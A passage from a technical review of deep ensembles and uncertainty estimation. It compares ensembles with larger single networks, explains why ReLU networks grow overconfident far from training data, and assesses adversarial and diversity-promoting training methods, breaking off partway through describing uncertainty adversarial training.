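| Brier score, CIFAR-10 | about 0.084 | about 0.084 |
| Brier score, CIFAR-10.1 | about 0.210 | about 0.210 |

The ensemble and the larger network also improved on a single ResNet-18 for much the same images. Their gains in Brier score had a correlation across images of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. Disagreement among the ensemble's members equals the expected gain from averaging their predictions, so Abe and colleagues concluded that it also estimates how much a larger network would improve the prediction.

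Part of this correlation is automatic, because both gains use the same small network's score as their baseline. An image on which that network happened to do badly will show a large gain for both. If the three scores varied independently and by equal amounts, the correlation would already be 0.5. Abe and colleagues also made a better comparison, with the similarity between two ensembles, or two single networks, of about the same accuracy, and found no significant difference.

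The single network matched the ensemble's accuracy but may have been much larger. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, describe it as four times as wide as a ResNet-18. A convolutional layer with four times as many inputs and outputs has sixteen times as many weights. If every layer was widened this way, the single network had about four times as many weights as the whole ensemble.

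### Effective robustness

One matched pair could be a coincidence, so Abe and colleagues also looked at many networks. Earlier studies had plotted networks' accuracy on shifted data against their accuracy on normal test data and found that most networks fall close to a line. A network has effective robustness if it lies above the line, which means it does better on shifted data than its normal accuracy predicts.

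They collected 137 existing CIFAR-10 networks and 78 existing ImageNet networks, trained more of their own, and added ensembles to the plots. The ensembles fell along the same line as the single networks. These are four of the models, tested on CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but takes its pictures from ImageNet:

| Model | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CINIC-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
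| Ensemble of VGG-11 networks | 93.4% | 67.9% |
| Ensemble of GoogLeNet networks | 93.7% | 69.1% |
| One WideResNet-18-2 | 93.9% | 68.6% |
| One WideResNet-18-4 | 94.3% | 68.8% |

Ensembling improved performance on both in-distribution and shifted data, but ensembles did no better on shifted data than single networks with the same in-distribution performance. The same held for NLL and the Brier score. Ensembles of different network designs and Monte Carlo dropout also showed this pattern.

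The evidence is weaker for calibration. A single network's ECE on normal data hardly predicted its ECE on shifted data, so there was no trend line to compare the ensembles against. On CIFAR-10.1, the ensembles had somewhat better ECE than single networks, but they had no advantage on a related score based on squared calibration errors. But the 2019 results for temperature scaling showed that good calibration on normal data is not enough to make a single network match an ensemble under strong corruption.

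### Why a wider network did not help in 2019

Ovadia and colleagues had seemingly reached the opposite conclusion, since doubling the filters in their CIFAR-10 network did not help under medium or strong corruption.

Ovadia and colleagues compared a wide network with its narrower version, whereas Abe and colleagues searched for a single network as accurate as the ensemble. Doubling the filters roughly quadruples the weights, but the 2019 ensemble had ten times as many weights as one network. The doubled network was therefore less than half as large as the ensemble and may have been too small.

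Abe and colleagues also used different data, mainly new collections of real photographs rather than artificially corrupted ones. Under strong artificial corruption, the relation between accuracy on normal and shifted data becomes looser even for single networks, but they still found that the results of ensembles and single networks overlapped heavily.

Both results can be true. Some single networks match an ensemble, but widening a given network does not reliably make it do so.

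### A theorem about random features

Dern and colleagues gave a mathematical reason to expect ensembles and large single models to behave alike. They studied random-feature regression, which resembles a neural network where only the last layer is trained. The model computes D random functions of the input, called features, and training sets only their weights. With more features than training points, many sets of weights fit the data exactly, and the model uses the set with the smallest weights. Gradient descent finds this solution if the weights start at zero.

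The theorem compares a single such model with infinitely many features to the average of infinitely many such models that each have a fixed number D of features, where D is larger than the number of training points. According to the theorem, both give the same prediction at every input, including inputs far from the training data.

The case of one training point makes the comparison concrete. Let $a_i$ be the value of feature i at the training input and $b_i$ its value at a new input. If the training target is y, the model predicts

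$$y \, \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sum_i a_i^2}.$$

As the number of features grows, the prediction approaches $y$ times the mean of $ab$ divided by the mean of $a^2$. The infinite ensemble instead computes the ratio for each small model and averages the ratios. For Gaussian features the two results are equal.

Dern and colleagues aimed to prove the equality without assuming Gaussian features, since the features of real networks are not Gaussian. They assumed that the features rarely take extreme values and that their values at the training inputs are never redundant, so that every model can fit the data exactly. These conditions are not quite enough for exact equality. Suppose there is one training input, with y = 1, and one new input. Each feature is equally likely to have the value 1 at both inputs, or 2 at the training input and 0 at the new one. The infinitely wide model predicts 0.5/2.5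 = 0.2 at the new input. A model with two features predicts 1, 0.2 or 0, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so an infinite ensemble of these models predicts the average, 0.35.

The gap shrinks quickly as the members get more features. With 200 features each, the ensemble's prediction in this example is about 0.201. This agrees with a simulation in which Dern and colleagues saw no difference between one infinitely wide model and an average of 10,000 smaller ones. So the practical conclusion still holds when each member has many more features than there are training points.

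The match between an ensemble and a single larger model also extends to finite models. With Gaussian features, the predictions of a model with D features trained on N points vary around the infinite-width prediction with a variance proportional to 1/(D − N − 1). For N = 12, the average of four models with 200 features each has a variance proportional to 1/748. One model with 800 features has a variance proportional to 1/787, which is only 5% lower.

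Disagreement then measures how far a typical member is from the infinitely wide model, but not how far that model is from the truth. In the special case of Gaussian features, disagreement is also proportional to a standard Bayesian measure of uncertainty. Dern and colleagues found that the two could differ substantially with the features common in neural networks.

The theorem may not carry over to ordinary neural networks, because training changes their features. Two networks that start from different weights can learn to rely on different properties of the data, and averaging them may have an effect that widening one of them does not. The theorem also assumes almost no regularisation. With a small penalty on large weights, the difference between the ensemble and the single model grows at most in proportion to the penalty, but many networks are trained with strong penalties. Dern and colleagues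 trained small neural networks on house prices and found that ensembles and single networks with the same total number of parameters had similar errors on ordinary test data.

### Disagreement shrinks as models grow

If disagreement measures what a larger model would improve, it should fall as the members get larger. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, observed this in two settings. In the first, he divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups of equal size, averaged the networks within each group, and measured the disagreement between the groups. It fell as the groups grew, as it must, because an average of twelve networks has about a twelfth of the variance of a single network. Disagreement also became slightly less useful for distinguishing house numbers from CIFAR-10 images.

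He then trained ensembles of ten networks on handwritten digits, starting with small networks and making them wider. Accuracy stayed about the same, while disagreement fell on both digits and pictures of clothing. The AUROC for telling clothing from digits still rose slightly. Detection depends on how the scores rank the inputs, so it need not get worse when disagreement falls everywhere. But an alarm threshold chosen for small networks could miss most unfamiliar inputs when used with larger networks.

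Kirsch suggested that a wide network is already a kind of ensemble, with many internal parts whose differences cancel out before the output. He extracted ten smaller networks from a single wide one and found that they disagreed about as much as ten separately trained networks. However, he had chosen the parts to be as different as possible while still classifying digits well, so some disagreement was to be expected. He also split pretrained image models by taking a separate prediction from each region of the image. The disagreement between regions sometimes indicated errors better than the original model's uncertainty did, but the results varied with the model and the score. He presents the idea as a hypothesis that fits the evidence.

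Language models show the same decline. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measured disagreement as the drop in NLL from averaging the members' log probabilities. The rest of a model's avoidable error, which the paper calls invisible, remains after averaging because the members share it.

In one family of models trained on web text, disagreement fell as $N^{-0.162}$ and shared error as $N^{-0.240}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. A model ten times as large would have 31% less disagreement and 42% less shared error. Because shared error falls faster, averaging removes a growing fraction of the avoidable error as models grow. Ensembles also became more competitive with a single model of the same total number of parameters as that total increased.

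More training data had much less effect on disagreement, which changed little after an initial phase in the small models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained themselves. This supports Abe and colleagues' view that disagreement reflects model size more than a lack of data. Disagreement was higher on specialised text such as chess games and chemical formulas, but it also fell there as the models grew.

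They also found that members differed less when they shared more of their training before separating. This matters because researchers often build an ensemble by fine-tuning one pretrained model several times, and all the members can then inherit the same errors from pretraining.

### When data are scarce

The comparison looks different when there is plenty of compute but little data. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained language models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words). They tuned the regularisation for each model size and extrapolated the loss on held-out text to infinite size:

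| Method | Estimated limit of the loss |
|---|---|
| One ever larger model | 3.43 |
| Ever more members with 300 million parameters each | 3.34 |
| The same, with training settings chosen for large ensembles | 3.27 |

An ensemble of three networks already did better than the estimated limit for a single model, which is not what the random-feature theorem would predict if it applied to these models. Kim and colleagues point to earlier theoretical work in which each network learns a different subset of the useful features in the data. The best settings for large ensembles fit that explanation, since they let each member overfit more than would be best for a single model.

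Kim and colleagues then trained one model with 300 million parameters to imitate an ensemble of eight. It kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement and beat the estimated limit for single models trained in the usual way. So a small single network could represent most of what the ensemble had learned, which fits the claim that one network can match an ensemble. But they needed the ensemble to train it, so there is still a good reason to train ensembles. They did not test whether the advantage grows or shrinks under distribution shift.

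*A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) describes another case in which an ensemble outperforms a single larger model. Its fourth theorem uses a simplified mathematical model of repeated training on the same data and covers models too small to fit that data exactly. If P is the size at which an exact fit becomes possible, an ensemble of five models of size P/2 can achieve a lower loss than any single model between P/2 and P in size, even if each single model's training is stopped at the best point. Dern and colleagues likewise found that ensembles and wide models differ when each ensemble member has fewer features than there are training points.

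Averaging pretrained image models is not guaranteed to help. In *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, Asare (2026) fine-tuned six pretrained models to classify brain tumours in MRI scans, and ensembles of them did not outperform the best single model. The six models had nearly equal accuracy on the internal test set, from 94.5% to 95.6%, but ranged from 77.6% to 95.0% on scans from another source. Unlike in the plots of Abe and colleagues, accuracy on the internal test predicted very little about accuracy on the shifted data. A hospital could not have identified the best single model from the internal test, which is a practical argument for averaging even when that model does as well as the ensemble.

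### Combining a standard model with a robust one

Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembles as a reliable way to improve a network, since an equally good single network can be hard to find and train. Their results also don't settle whether averaging could help more if the members had learned to rely on different features. Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, tried this with a standard model and one trained or adapted to avoid features that might fail on new data. This usually made the second model better on shifted data and worse on normal data.

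They first used a form of temperature scaling to match each model's average confidence to its accuracy on normal data, then averaged the models' probabilities. Without this step, an overconfident model can dominate the average. Suppose there are two classes, and the standard model assigns a probability of 0.99 to the wrong one while the robust model assigns 0.80 to the right one. The average for the right class is 0.405, so the ensemble is wrong. If calibration lowers the standard model's confidence to 0.70, the average rises to 0.55 and the ensemble is right.

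Across eleven natural shifts, such as satellite images from a new region or photographs in place of sketches, the average accuracies were:

| Model | Normal data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.7% | 65.2% |
| Robust | 86.8% | 72.3% |
| Calibrated ensemble of both | 90.3% | 74.5% |

The ensemble also did better than two standard models or two robust ones. On ImageNet, the robust model was CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images to written descriptions, used without fine-tuning. It correctly classified 68.4% of normal images and 77.5% of artistic renditions, compared with 81.7% and 52.4% for a fine-tuned version. The ensemble reached 82.0% on normal images and did at least as well as the robust model on the renditions.

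This does not contradict the finding that mixing network designs gives no effective robustness, because Abe and colleagues chose members with similar accuracy on normal data and did not set out to include robust ones. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, most of the gain on shifted data came from the robust member. Averaging added 2.2 percentage points and removed the accuracy loss on normal data. None of their robust models used adversarial training, so the results do not show whether an adversarially trained member would contribute in the same way.

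Averaging the standard and robust models helps if the features that the standard model relies on weaken or disappear, because its predictions become less useful but do not consistently favour the wrong class. Averaging can do harm if those features come to indicate the wrong class. In one test, waterbirds mostly appeared against water in the training data but against land in the shifted data. On the hardest group of images, the standard model was right 60.4% of the time and the robust model 88.1%, and the ensemble fell between them. If such a reversal is expected, the robust model alone is the better choice.

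## Inputs far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that standard networks become almost certain of one class on inputs much further from the training data than the shifted photographs in the benchmarks. Averaging the predictions of several networks limits this certainty only where the networks pick different classes.

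### Why ReLU networks become certain

The proof covers networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute max(0, t). Each unit is linear on either side of zero, so the network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region the softmax inputs are a linear function Vx + a. Convolutions and pooling keep the network piecewise linear, so the result applies to most standard image classifiers.

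Now multiply an input x by a growing number α, so that it moves along a ray from the origin. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can never return to it. There are only finitely many, so the ray eventually stays in one for good. From then on, the softmax input of class k is

$$\alpha \,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k,$$

where v_k is row k of V. The class with the largest v_k · x pulls away from the others at a constant rate, and its probability tends to 1.

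The theorem requires that no two rows of V are identical in any region, because the scores of the two corresponding classes would never separate. It also requires inputs that can grow without limit. It holds for almost every x, and the exceptions are directions where the two leading classes tie.

Take a network with one input and two classes, A and B, and let the softmax input of A minus that of B be

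$$s(x) = 2\max(0, x) - 1.5\max(0, x - 2) - 1.$$

Suppose the training data lie between 0 and 2. Beyond 2, the difference is 0.5x + 2.

| x | s(x) | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.953 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.982 |
| 10 | 7 | 0.9991 |
| 20 | 12 | 0.99999 |

When x is below 0, both units are off, so the probability of B stays at 0.73 no matter how negative x becomes. The condition on the rows of V excludes this case, which Hein and colleagues could hardly imagine occurring in a normally trained network.

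Temperature scaling only moves the problem farther from the training data. With T = 5, the probability of A at x = 10 falls to 0.80, but at x = 100 it is back to 0.99997. In radial basis function networks, the units respond to the distance from stored points, and their outputs fade to zero far away. Hein and colleagues proved that the predictions of these networks approach an even split between the classes there, so the softmax alone does not cause the problem.

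### An average of certain networks

As an input moves away from the training data, each ReLU network in an ensemble gives its predicted class a probability that tends to 1, so the ensemble's average probability for a class tends to the share of members that predict it. With five members, the ensemble's confidence tends to 1 if they all predict the same class and to 0.6 if they split three to two. Five members can predict at most five of ten classes, so the limiting confidence is at least 0.2, which is above the 0.1 of a uniform prediction.

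Far from the training data, averaging still helps if the labels apply there and at least one member is right. A single network's NLL grows without limit as it becomes certain of the wrong class. If one member in five becomes certain of the correct class, the ensemble's NLL levels off at no more than log 5, or about 1.61, but if all five become certain of the same wrong class, it also grows without limit.

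Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, proved a related result for several measures of uncertainty. The highest averaged probability, the variance of the members' probabilities, the entropy of the average and the mutual information all settle at fixed values as one input feature grows and the others stay fixed. The proof assumes that the members are ReLU networks and that each member's matrix V has no zero entries in the region where the input ends up. A zero entry means that the feature has no effect on some class's softmax input there, which can happen when a decision boundary runs parallel to that feature's axis.

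The fixed value in the theorem can still be high. If five members split three to two, their mutual information settles at 0.67, which could be high enough to trigger an alarm. But the value no longer depends on distance, so an input a thousand times further away gets the same value. On a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes, Ulmer and Cinà found large open areas of constant uncertainty for an ordinary ensemble. These areas were less apparent for an ensemble whose training encouraged the members to differ.

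Averaging over a full distribution of weights gives a better guarantee than averaging a few trained networks. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that an approximate Gaussian distribution over the weights removes the overconfidence, and that applying it only to the last layer, which takes little compute, is enough. Suppose the slope of s in the outermost region is Gaussian with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. About 84% of draws have a positive slope, so the full average tends to 0.84 for class A. Five independent draws would all have a positive slope 42% of the time, and the ensemble would then become certain of class A.

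### The limited reach of adversarial training

With pixel values between 0 and 1, adversarial training in the 2017 recipe constrains predictions only within ε = 0.01 of the training points. A pixel of uniform random noise differs from any fixed value by at least 0.25 on average. A noise image is therefore typically at least 25 times as far from any training image as an adversarial copy is from its original, and the loss has no term for predictions at that distance.

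Adversarial training keeps the original labels on copies within ε, which rewards high confidence in the correct class. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, argued that a network cannot sensibly extend such confidence to arbitrary inputs. Training could still affect distant predictions indirectly, because they depend on the same weights, so they tested this on single networks. They started from random noise images and searched within a small distance of each for the version with the highest confidence. The table gives the share of these images that passed a confidence threshold set to accept 99% of correctly classified test images.

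| Training | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 87.1% | 83.3% |
| Adversarial, half of each batch | 100% | 86.3% | 75.0% |
| Adversarial, whole batch | 100% | 81.0% | 72.5% |
| Adversarial, with fading labels | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Standard adversarial training hardly helped, although it used a stronger attack than FGSM and a larger ε than the 2017 recipe. Stutz and colleagues' own method, in the last row, changes the target as an altered input moves away from the original. The target shifts gradually from the correct label to equal probabilities for all classes at distance ε. The network then tended to keep its confidence low beyond that distance, even though it had never trained on noise. The fixed label in standard adversarial training therefore matters at least as much as the small ε.

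Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, tested an ensemble of five networks trained on FGSM examples at ε = 0.01, which is close to the 2017 recipe. They checked that the regions around 200 noise images contained no training or test images, then searched those regions for confident predictions. On all five data sets, every search found an image on which the ensemble was more confident than on the median normal image.

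These regions were large, and the search used the networks' gradients, so the result describes the worst case. On noise without a search, the ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.966, compared with 0.968 for a single ordinary network. With CIFAR-100, the ensemble had an AUROC of 0.366 and the single network had 0.933. Meinke and Hein did not include an ensemble without adversarial training, so the cause of this failure is unclear.

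### Adversarial training on noise

Hein and colleagues proposed applying the adversarial search to noise. Their method, adversarial confidence-enhancing training (ACET), adds a second term to the ordinary loss:

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\max_{|u_j - z_j| \le \epsilon}\; \max_k \log p_k(u)\Big].$$

Here z is a noise image and u is an altered version of it. For each z, training searches for the u on which the network is most confident, then lowers that confidence. Half of the noise images were training images with their pixels shuffled, and half were uniform noise. The researchers blurred all of them and stretched their contrast. They used ε = 0.3, and noise images made up half of each batch.

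They also tried lowering confidence on the noise images without a search. The table shows average confidence for networks trained on CIFAR-10, where the lowest possible value is 0.1.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise without search | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
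| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise after a search | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

The search was needed to keep confidence low throughout the neighbourhood of each noise image, and it did not reduce accuracy. It also helped on house numbers, but not on photographs that look more like the training data.

The theorem also applies to networks trained with ACET. Hein and colleagues multiplied noise images by an increasing factor until the network was 99.9% confident. For CIFAR-10, the median factor was 8.1 with ordinary training and 45.3 with ACET. For CIFAR-100, it was 9.9 with both.

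ACET also depends on the choice of noise. Meinke and Hein compared a version trained around small photographs from a large general collection with one trained around uniform noise. They ran their search around uniform noise, which should have favoured the second version. On CIFAR-10, the search succeeded in 0% of cases against the first version and 64.5% against the second. On CIFAR-100, the rates were 3.5% and 96.5%. They attribute this to the shape of the search regions, which overlapped little with the regions around noise used to train the second version. ACET therefore has a similar ε problem, but with noise images in place of training images.

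### Whether real inputs lie that far away

Pixel values have a fixed range, so an image cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, argue that the theorem is a poor guide to unfamiliar images. Scaling up an input strengthens all the features a network has detected, but an unfamiliar image usually contains few of the patterns its filters respond to, so the features are weaker and the softmax is less confident.

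They trained networks on each of five image sets and used the other four as unfamiliar inputs. The average AUROC was 0.884, which is 11.6 points below a perfect score. They attributed 4.2 of those points to unfamiliar inputs landing in regions where the softmax is confident, including the effect of ambiguous training images. They attributed the other 7.4 to unfamiliar and normal images having the same final features, so that no change to the output layer can separate them. This split assumes that their model of the normal features was accurate.

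Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found similar behaviour on eight data sets. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions drifted towards the average label distribution, which is the best prediction without seeing the input. This happened because the features shrank, leaving the constants in the network to determine the output. Adversarial inputs did not produce this drift. Where it does occur, ensemble members may all make similarly uncertain predictions, so their disagreement would be low even though the entropy of their average is high.

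In a benchmark from *probly* (2026), deep ensembles were clearly better than a single network at detecting pictures of textures and of plants and animals outside the training classes. These count as "far" inputs in the benchmark, but they are still ordinary photographs.

The objection has limits even for images. When Hein and colleagues clipped their enlarged noise images back to the valid pixel range, ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of them. Networks trained with ACET were that confident on 0% of the images for MNIST and CIFAR-100, 3.4% for CIFAR-10 and 50.2% for SVHN.

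Other data have no fixed range. A weight entered in a hospital record in grams instead of kilograms is a thousand times too large, which is close to the case Ulmer and Cinà analysed. In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) tested six methods on three synthetic data sets with continuous features. All six were reasonably well calibrated on ordinary test data, but none of the four deep-learning methods, two of which were ensembles, consistently gave higher uncertainty away from the training data. The three researchers caution against generalising beyond these data sets.

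### Models that use distance

Another approach makes uncertainty depend directly on distance from the training data. Meinke and Hein fitted one density model to the in-distribution data and a broader one to background images. They then averaged the network's prediction with a uniform prediction over the classes, weighting the first by the in-distribution density and the second by the background density. With ten classes and a network that is certain of its answer, the averaged prediction has a confidence of 0.91 if the in-distribution density is nine times the background density, and 0.19 if the ratio is reversed. Far from the data, the in-distribution density falls faster than the background density, so the prediction provably approaches uniform.

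On CIFAR-10, this raised the error rate only from 5.6% to 5.8%, and the AUROC for detecting house numbers rose from 0.958 to 0.982. Training for low confidence on the background images without density models gave 0.988, so the extra images, rather than the density models that provide the guarantee, probably account for the better detection.

Gaussian processes also become more uncertain farther from the training data, but their computation grows with the cube of the number of training points. *Draining Fictitious Knots* (Ataei, Khojasteh and Dhiman, 2026) studies an alternative that needs less computation, a network of smooth curves with an error bound that is small near selected training points. The original bound treats each input coordinate separately, so with training points at (−1, 0) and (1, 2), it is also small at (−1, 2) and (1, 0), where there are no data.

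Their correction adds to the uncertainty a term that grows with the distance to the nearest selected point. They measured how often uncertainty rises as a test point moves away from that point. The correction raised this share from about 85% to 98–99% on a two-dimensional problem and a face dataset with 100 input dimensions, matching Gaussian processes. This is unsurprising because the added term grows with distance, and the share does not measure whether the uncertainty matches the actual error.

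Distance from the training data can also be the wrong criterion for rejecting an input. In a test in *Exactness at Inference* (2026), the data followed a repeating law and the training set covered 61% of one period. For 56.3% of the distant test inputs, the same point in the cycle appeared in the training data, so a formula that captured the repetition gave almost exact answers. A detector based on distance rejected all of these inputs. An ensemble of six networks got them wrong, and its members disagreed too little for the size of the errors. Their average disagreement was still higher on these inputs (0.78) than on those whose answers the training data did not determine (0.57).

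## Ensembles trained with adversarial examples and tested on unfamiliar data

Two studies trained the same kind of ensemble with and without adversarial examples and tested both versions on unfamiliar data. Ordinary adversarial training, which keeps the original labels, made little difference on average. Perturbations that targeted disagreement among the ensemble's members often had a larger effect, but the tests of them have weaknesses.

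### Agreement by chance

Jain, Liu and colleagues (2020) worried in *Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles* that a handful of networks might agree by chance on an input far from the training data. The ensemble would then look confident although no nearby data support its prediction, a problem they call uncertainty collapse.

Suppose the predictions of four networks at a distant input are independent draws from one Gaussian. The variance among the four will be less than a tenth of the Gaussian's variance about 6% of the time, but with 120 networks this practically never happens.

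Chance is only part of the explanation, however. Jain and colleagues fitted small networks to a wavy curve, with training data in only two regions. The ensemble was overconfident to the left of the data, even with 120 members, so the networks must have extrapolated in similar ways.

de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Anti-Regularized Ensembles provide reliable out-of-distribution uncertainty quantification*, also call overconfidence outside the training domain a major limitation of deep ensembles. Their remedy is to encourage large weights, the opposite of the usual regularisation, so that the members fit the training data but differ elsewhere.

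### Rewarding disagreement on random inputs

Jain and colleagues' own remedy, Maximize Overall Diversity (MOD), rewards the members for disagreeing on random inputs. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[\ell(\theta_m, x, y)\big] \;-\; \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\big[\mathrm{Var}_m\, \mu_m(x)\big].$$

The first term is the members' average NLL on the training data. The second is a constant γ times the variance of their predicted means on inputs drawn from a distribution Q.

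If four members predict 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 at a random input, the variance is 0.005. If they predict 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, it is 0.085. With γ = 5, moving from the first set of predictions to the second lowers the objective at that input by 0.4. Training will push the members' predictions apart if doing so raises the loss on the training data by less than 0.4. Jain and colleagues recommend the largest γ that does not worsen predictions on held-out normal data.

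They chose Q to be uniform over all possible inputs, since nobody knows which unfamiliar inputs will turn up. With N possible inputs, a uniform distribution gives each a probability of 1/N. Any other distribution gives some input less than that, and would be a worse match if the unfamiliar data consisted of that input alone. The uniform distribution therefore protects against the worst case, but when the inputs are photographs, nearly all samples drawn from it are noise.

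They also tested three variants. MOD-in rewards disagreement on the training inputs, and MOD-R gives more weight to random inputs that lie far from the training data. MOD-Adv first moves each random input one gradient step towards lower disagreement, then rewards disagreement there. Like ordinary adversarial training, it moves inputs in the direction that worsens the training objective, but it starts from random inputs instead of training examples and does not assign labels to the moved inputs.

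### Protein binding and faces

The main comparison was between ensembles of four networks, including a plain deep ensemble and one trained on FGSM examples. The first task was to predict how strongly each of 38 proteins binds to DNA sequences of eight bases, with 300 training sequences per protein. One unfamiliar test set contained the 10% of sequences that bind most strongly, and another contained sequences in which more than 80% of the bases are G or C.

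The other task was to estimate age from photographs, with 2,000 pictures of men for training and the oldest 10% of people held out. The table gives the average NLL for both tasks.

| Test | Plain ensemble | With adversarial training | MOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest binders, unfamiliar | 0.749 | 0.744 | 0.715 |
| Strongest binders, normal data | −0.427 | −0.431 | −0.431 |
| Sequences rich in G and C, unfamiliar | −0.694 | −0.701 | −0.701 |
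| Sequences rich in G and C, normal data | −0.565 | −0.574 | −0.573 |
| Faces, unfamiliar | 1.310 | 1.235 | 1.129 |
| Faces, normal data | −0.219 | −0.242 | −0.231 |

Adversarial training improved every score, but by less than 0.01 on the DNA data. The plain ensemble's NLL was 1.18 higher on the strongest binders than on normal data. Adversarial training reduced that gap by only 0.005, and MOD by only 0.033.

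In this experiment, the strongest evidence for adversarial training comes from familiar data. On normal faces, it had the best NLL of all the methods, and its gain was more than three times the standard error. Its measured gain on unfamiliar faces was larger, at 0.075, but only about 1.2 times its standard error because the results varied a lot between the 20 training runs. MOD's gain on unfamiliar faces was 0.181, about 2.7 times its standard error.

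MOD-Adv scored 1.155 on unfamiliar faces, no better than MOD without the search. Hein and colleagues, however, found the search essential for keeping confidence low on noise images.

### Nine tables of measurements

Jain and colleagues also used nine tabular data sets, most of which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had used in 2017. This time the unfamiliar test set was the 5% of examples with the highest targets. These are the NLLs on those examples, averaged over ten random splits:

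| Data set | Plain ensemble | With adversarial training | MOD | MOD-Adv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | −0.83 | −0.92 | −0.90 | −0.95 |
| Yacht | −1.60 | −1.76 | −1.80 | −1.95 |
| Naval propulsion | −2.58 | −1.38 | −2.73 | −2.63 |
| Red wine | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Power plant | −1.73 | −1.73 | −1.64 | −1.67 |
| Protein | 1.16 | 1.18 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| Kin8nm | −1.98 | −1.97 | −2.00 | −2.03 |
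| Boston housing | 1.59 | 1.24 | 0.57 | 1.52 |
| Energy | −1.59 | −1.78 | −1.74 | −1.77 |

Adversarial training improved the average on five data sets and worsened it on four. Every difference except the one on Naval propulsion was within the spread between splits.

On Naval propulsion, adversarial training seriously harmed performance on both normal and unfamiliar data. On normal test data, it worsened the ensemble's NLL from −2.74 to −1.51, so averaging four networks did not remove the harm. The 2017 paper had reported similar harm for a single network but gave no figures for an ensemble.

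The perturbations may have been too large. Jain and colleagues tuned over step sizes of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, none of which is close to the 1% used in the 2017 recipe. But MOD-R and MOD-in also did much worse than the plain ensemble on this data set, so something else in the training may have contributed.

The Naval propulsion data set also affects the paper's statistics. Jain and colleagues tested on each data set whether MOD beat adversarial training, then combined the nine results into a single p-value of 4.9 × 10⁻⁷. Yet MOD had the better average on only four of the nine. Their method of combining p-values lets one overwhelming result outweigh several unfavourable ones. A rough calculation from the published means and spreads suggests that Naval propulsion could produce a p-value that small even if the two methods were equal on the other eight data sets. The paper doesn't test adversarial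 training against the plain ensemble directly.

### Test sets chosen by their outcomes

Another problem is that the researchers selected most of these unfamiliar sets by target rather than input. Suppose people with a certain kind of face are equally likely to be any age from 50 to 80, and everyone over 70 is held out. A model that predicts this spread correctly will underestimate the age of every held-out person. A model with wider predictions may get a better NLL without detecting anything unfamiliar in the photographs.

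Only the sequences rich in G and C were selected by their inputs. Adversarial training and MOD did equally well on them, but this change of distribution did not make the model fail, and these sequences were easier than normal ones. The plain ensemble's typical error was 0.119 on them and 0.142 on normal sequences.

Jain and colleagues tested the disagreement more directly by having the ensemble search for the DNA sequence that binds most strongly to each of the 38 proteins. In each of 30 rounds, the ensemble chose ten new sequences to measure. It ranked sequences by predicted binding plus disagreement, so useful disagreement should lead it to good sequences sooner. MOD did better than the plain ensemble on 26 proteins and better than the adversarially trained one on 24. The small difference between these counts suggests that adversarial training did not make disagreement a much better guide.

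### Attacking disagreement instead of the label

Everett, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Epistemic Uncertainty Adversarial Training*, tested image classifiers on inputs from other data sets. Each ensemble had five convolutional networks with dropout. At test time they ran each network ten times with different units switched off, which gave 50 predictions per image. They used the mutual information among these predictions to detect unfamiliar images.

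They trained these ensembles in three ways. Ordinary training used clean images. Label adversarial training used equal numbers of clean images and FGSM-perturbed copies with the original labels, with the step size ε drawn at random between 0 and 0.02 for each batch. Uncertainty adversarial training, their own method, perturbed images to change how much the ensemble's members disagreed.

Let U(x) be the mutual information among the predictions for image x. The method first moves the image in the direction that lowers it:

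$$x' = x - \epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x U(x)).$$

It then measures how much the disagreement changed, as a fraction of the largest entropy possible with K classes:

$$\Delta = \frac{U(x') - U(x)}{\log K}.$$

Finally, it compares this change with a target that grows with the size of the step. The total loss is

$$\ell(\theta, x, y) + 5\left(\Delta - \frac{\epsilon}{0.02}\right)^2,$$

where the first term is the ordinary classification loss on the clean image, averaged over the networks.

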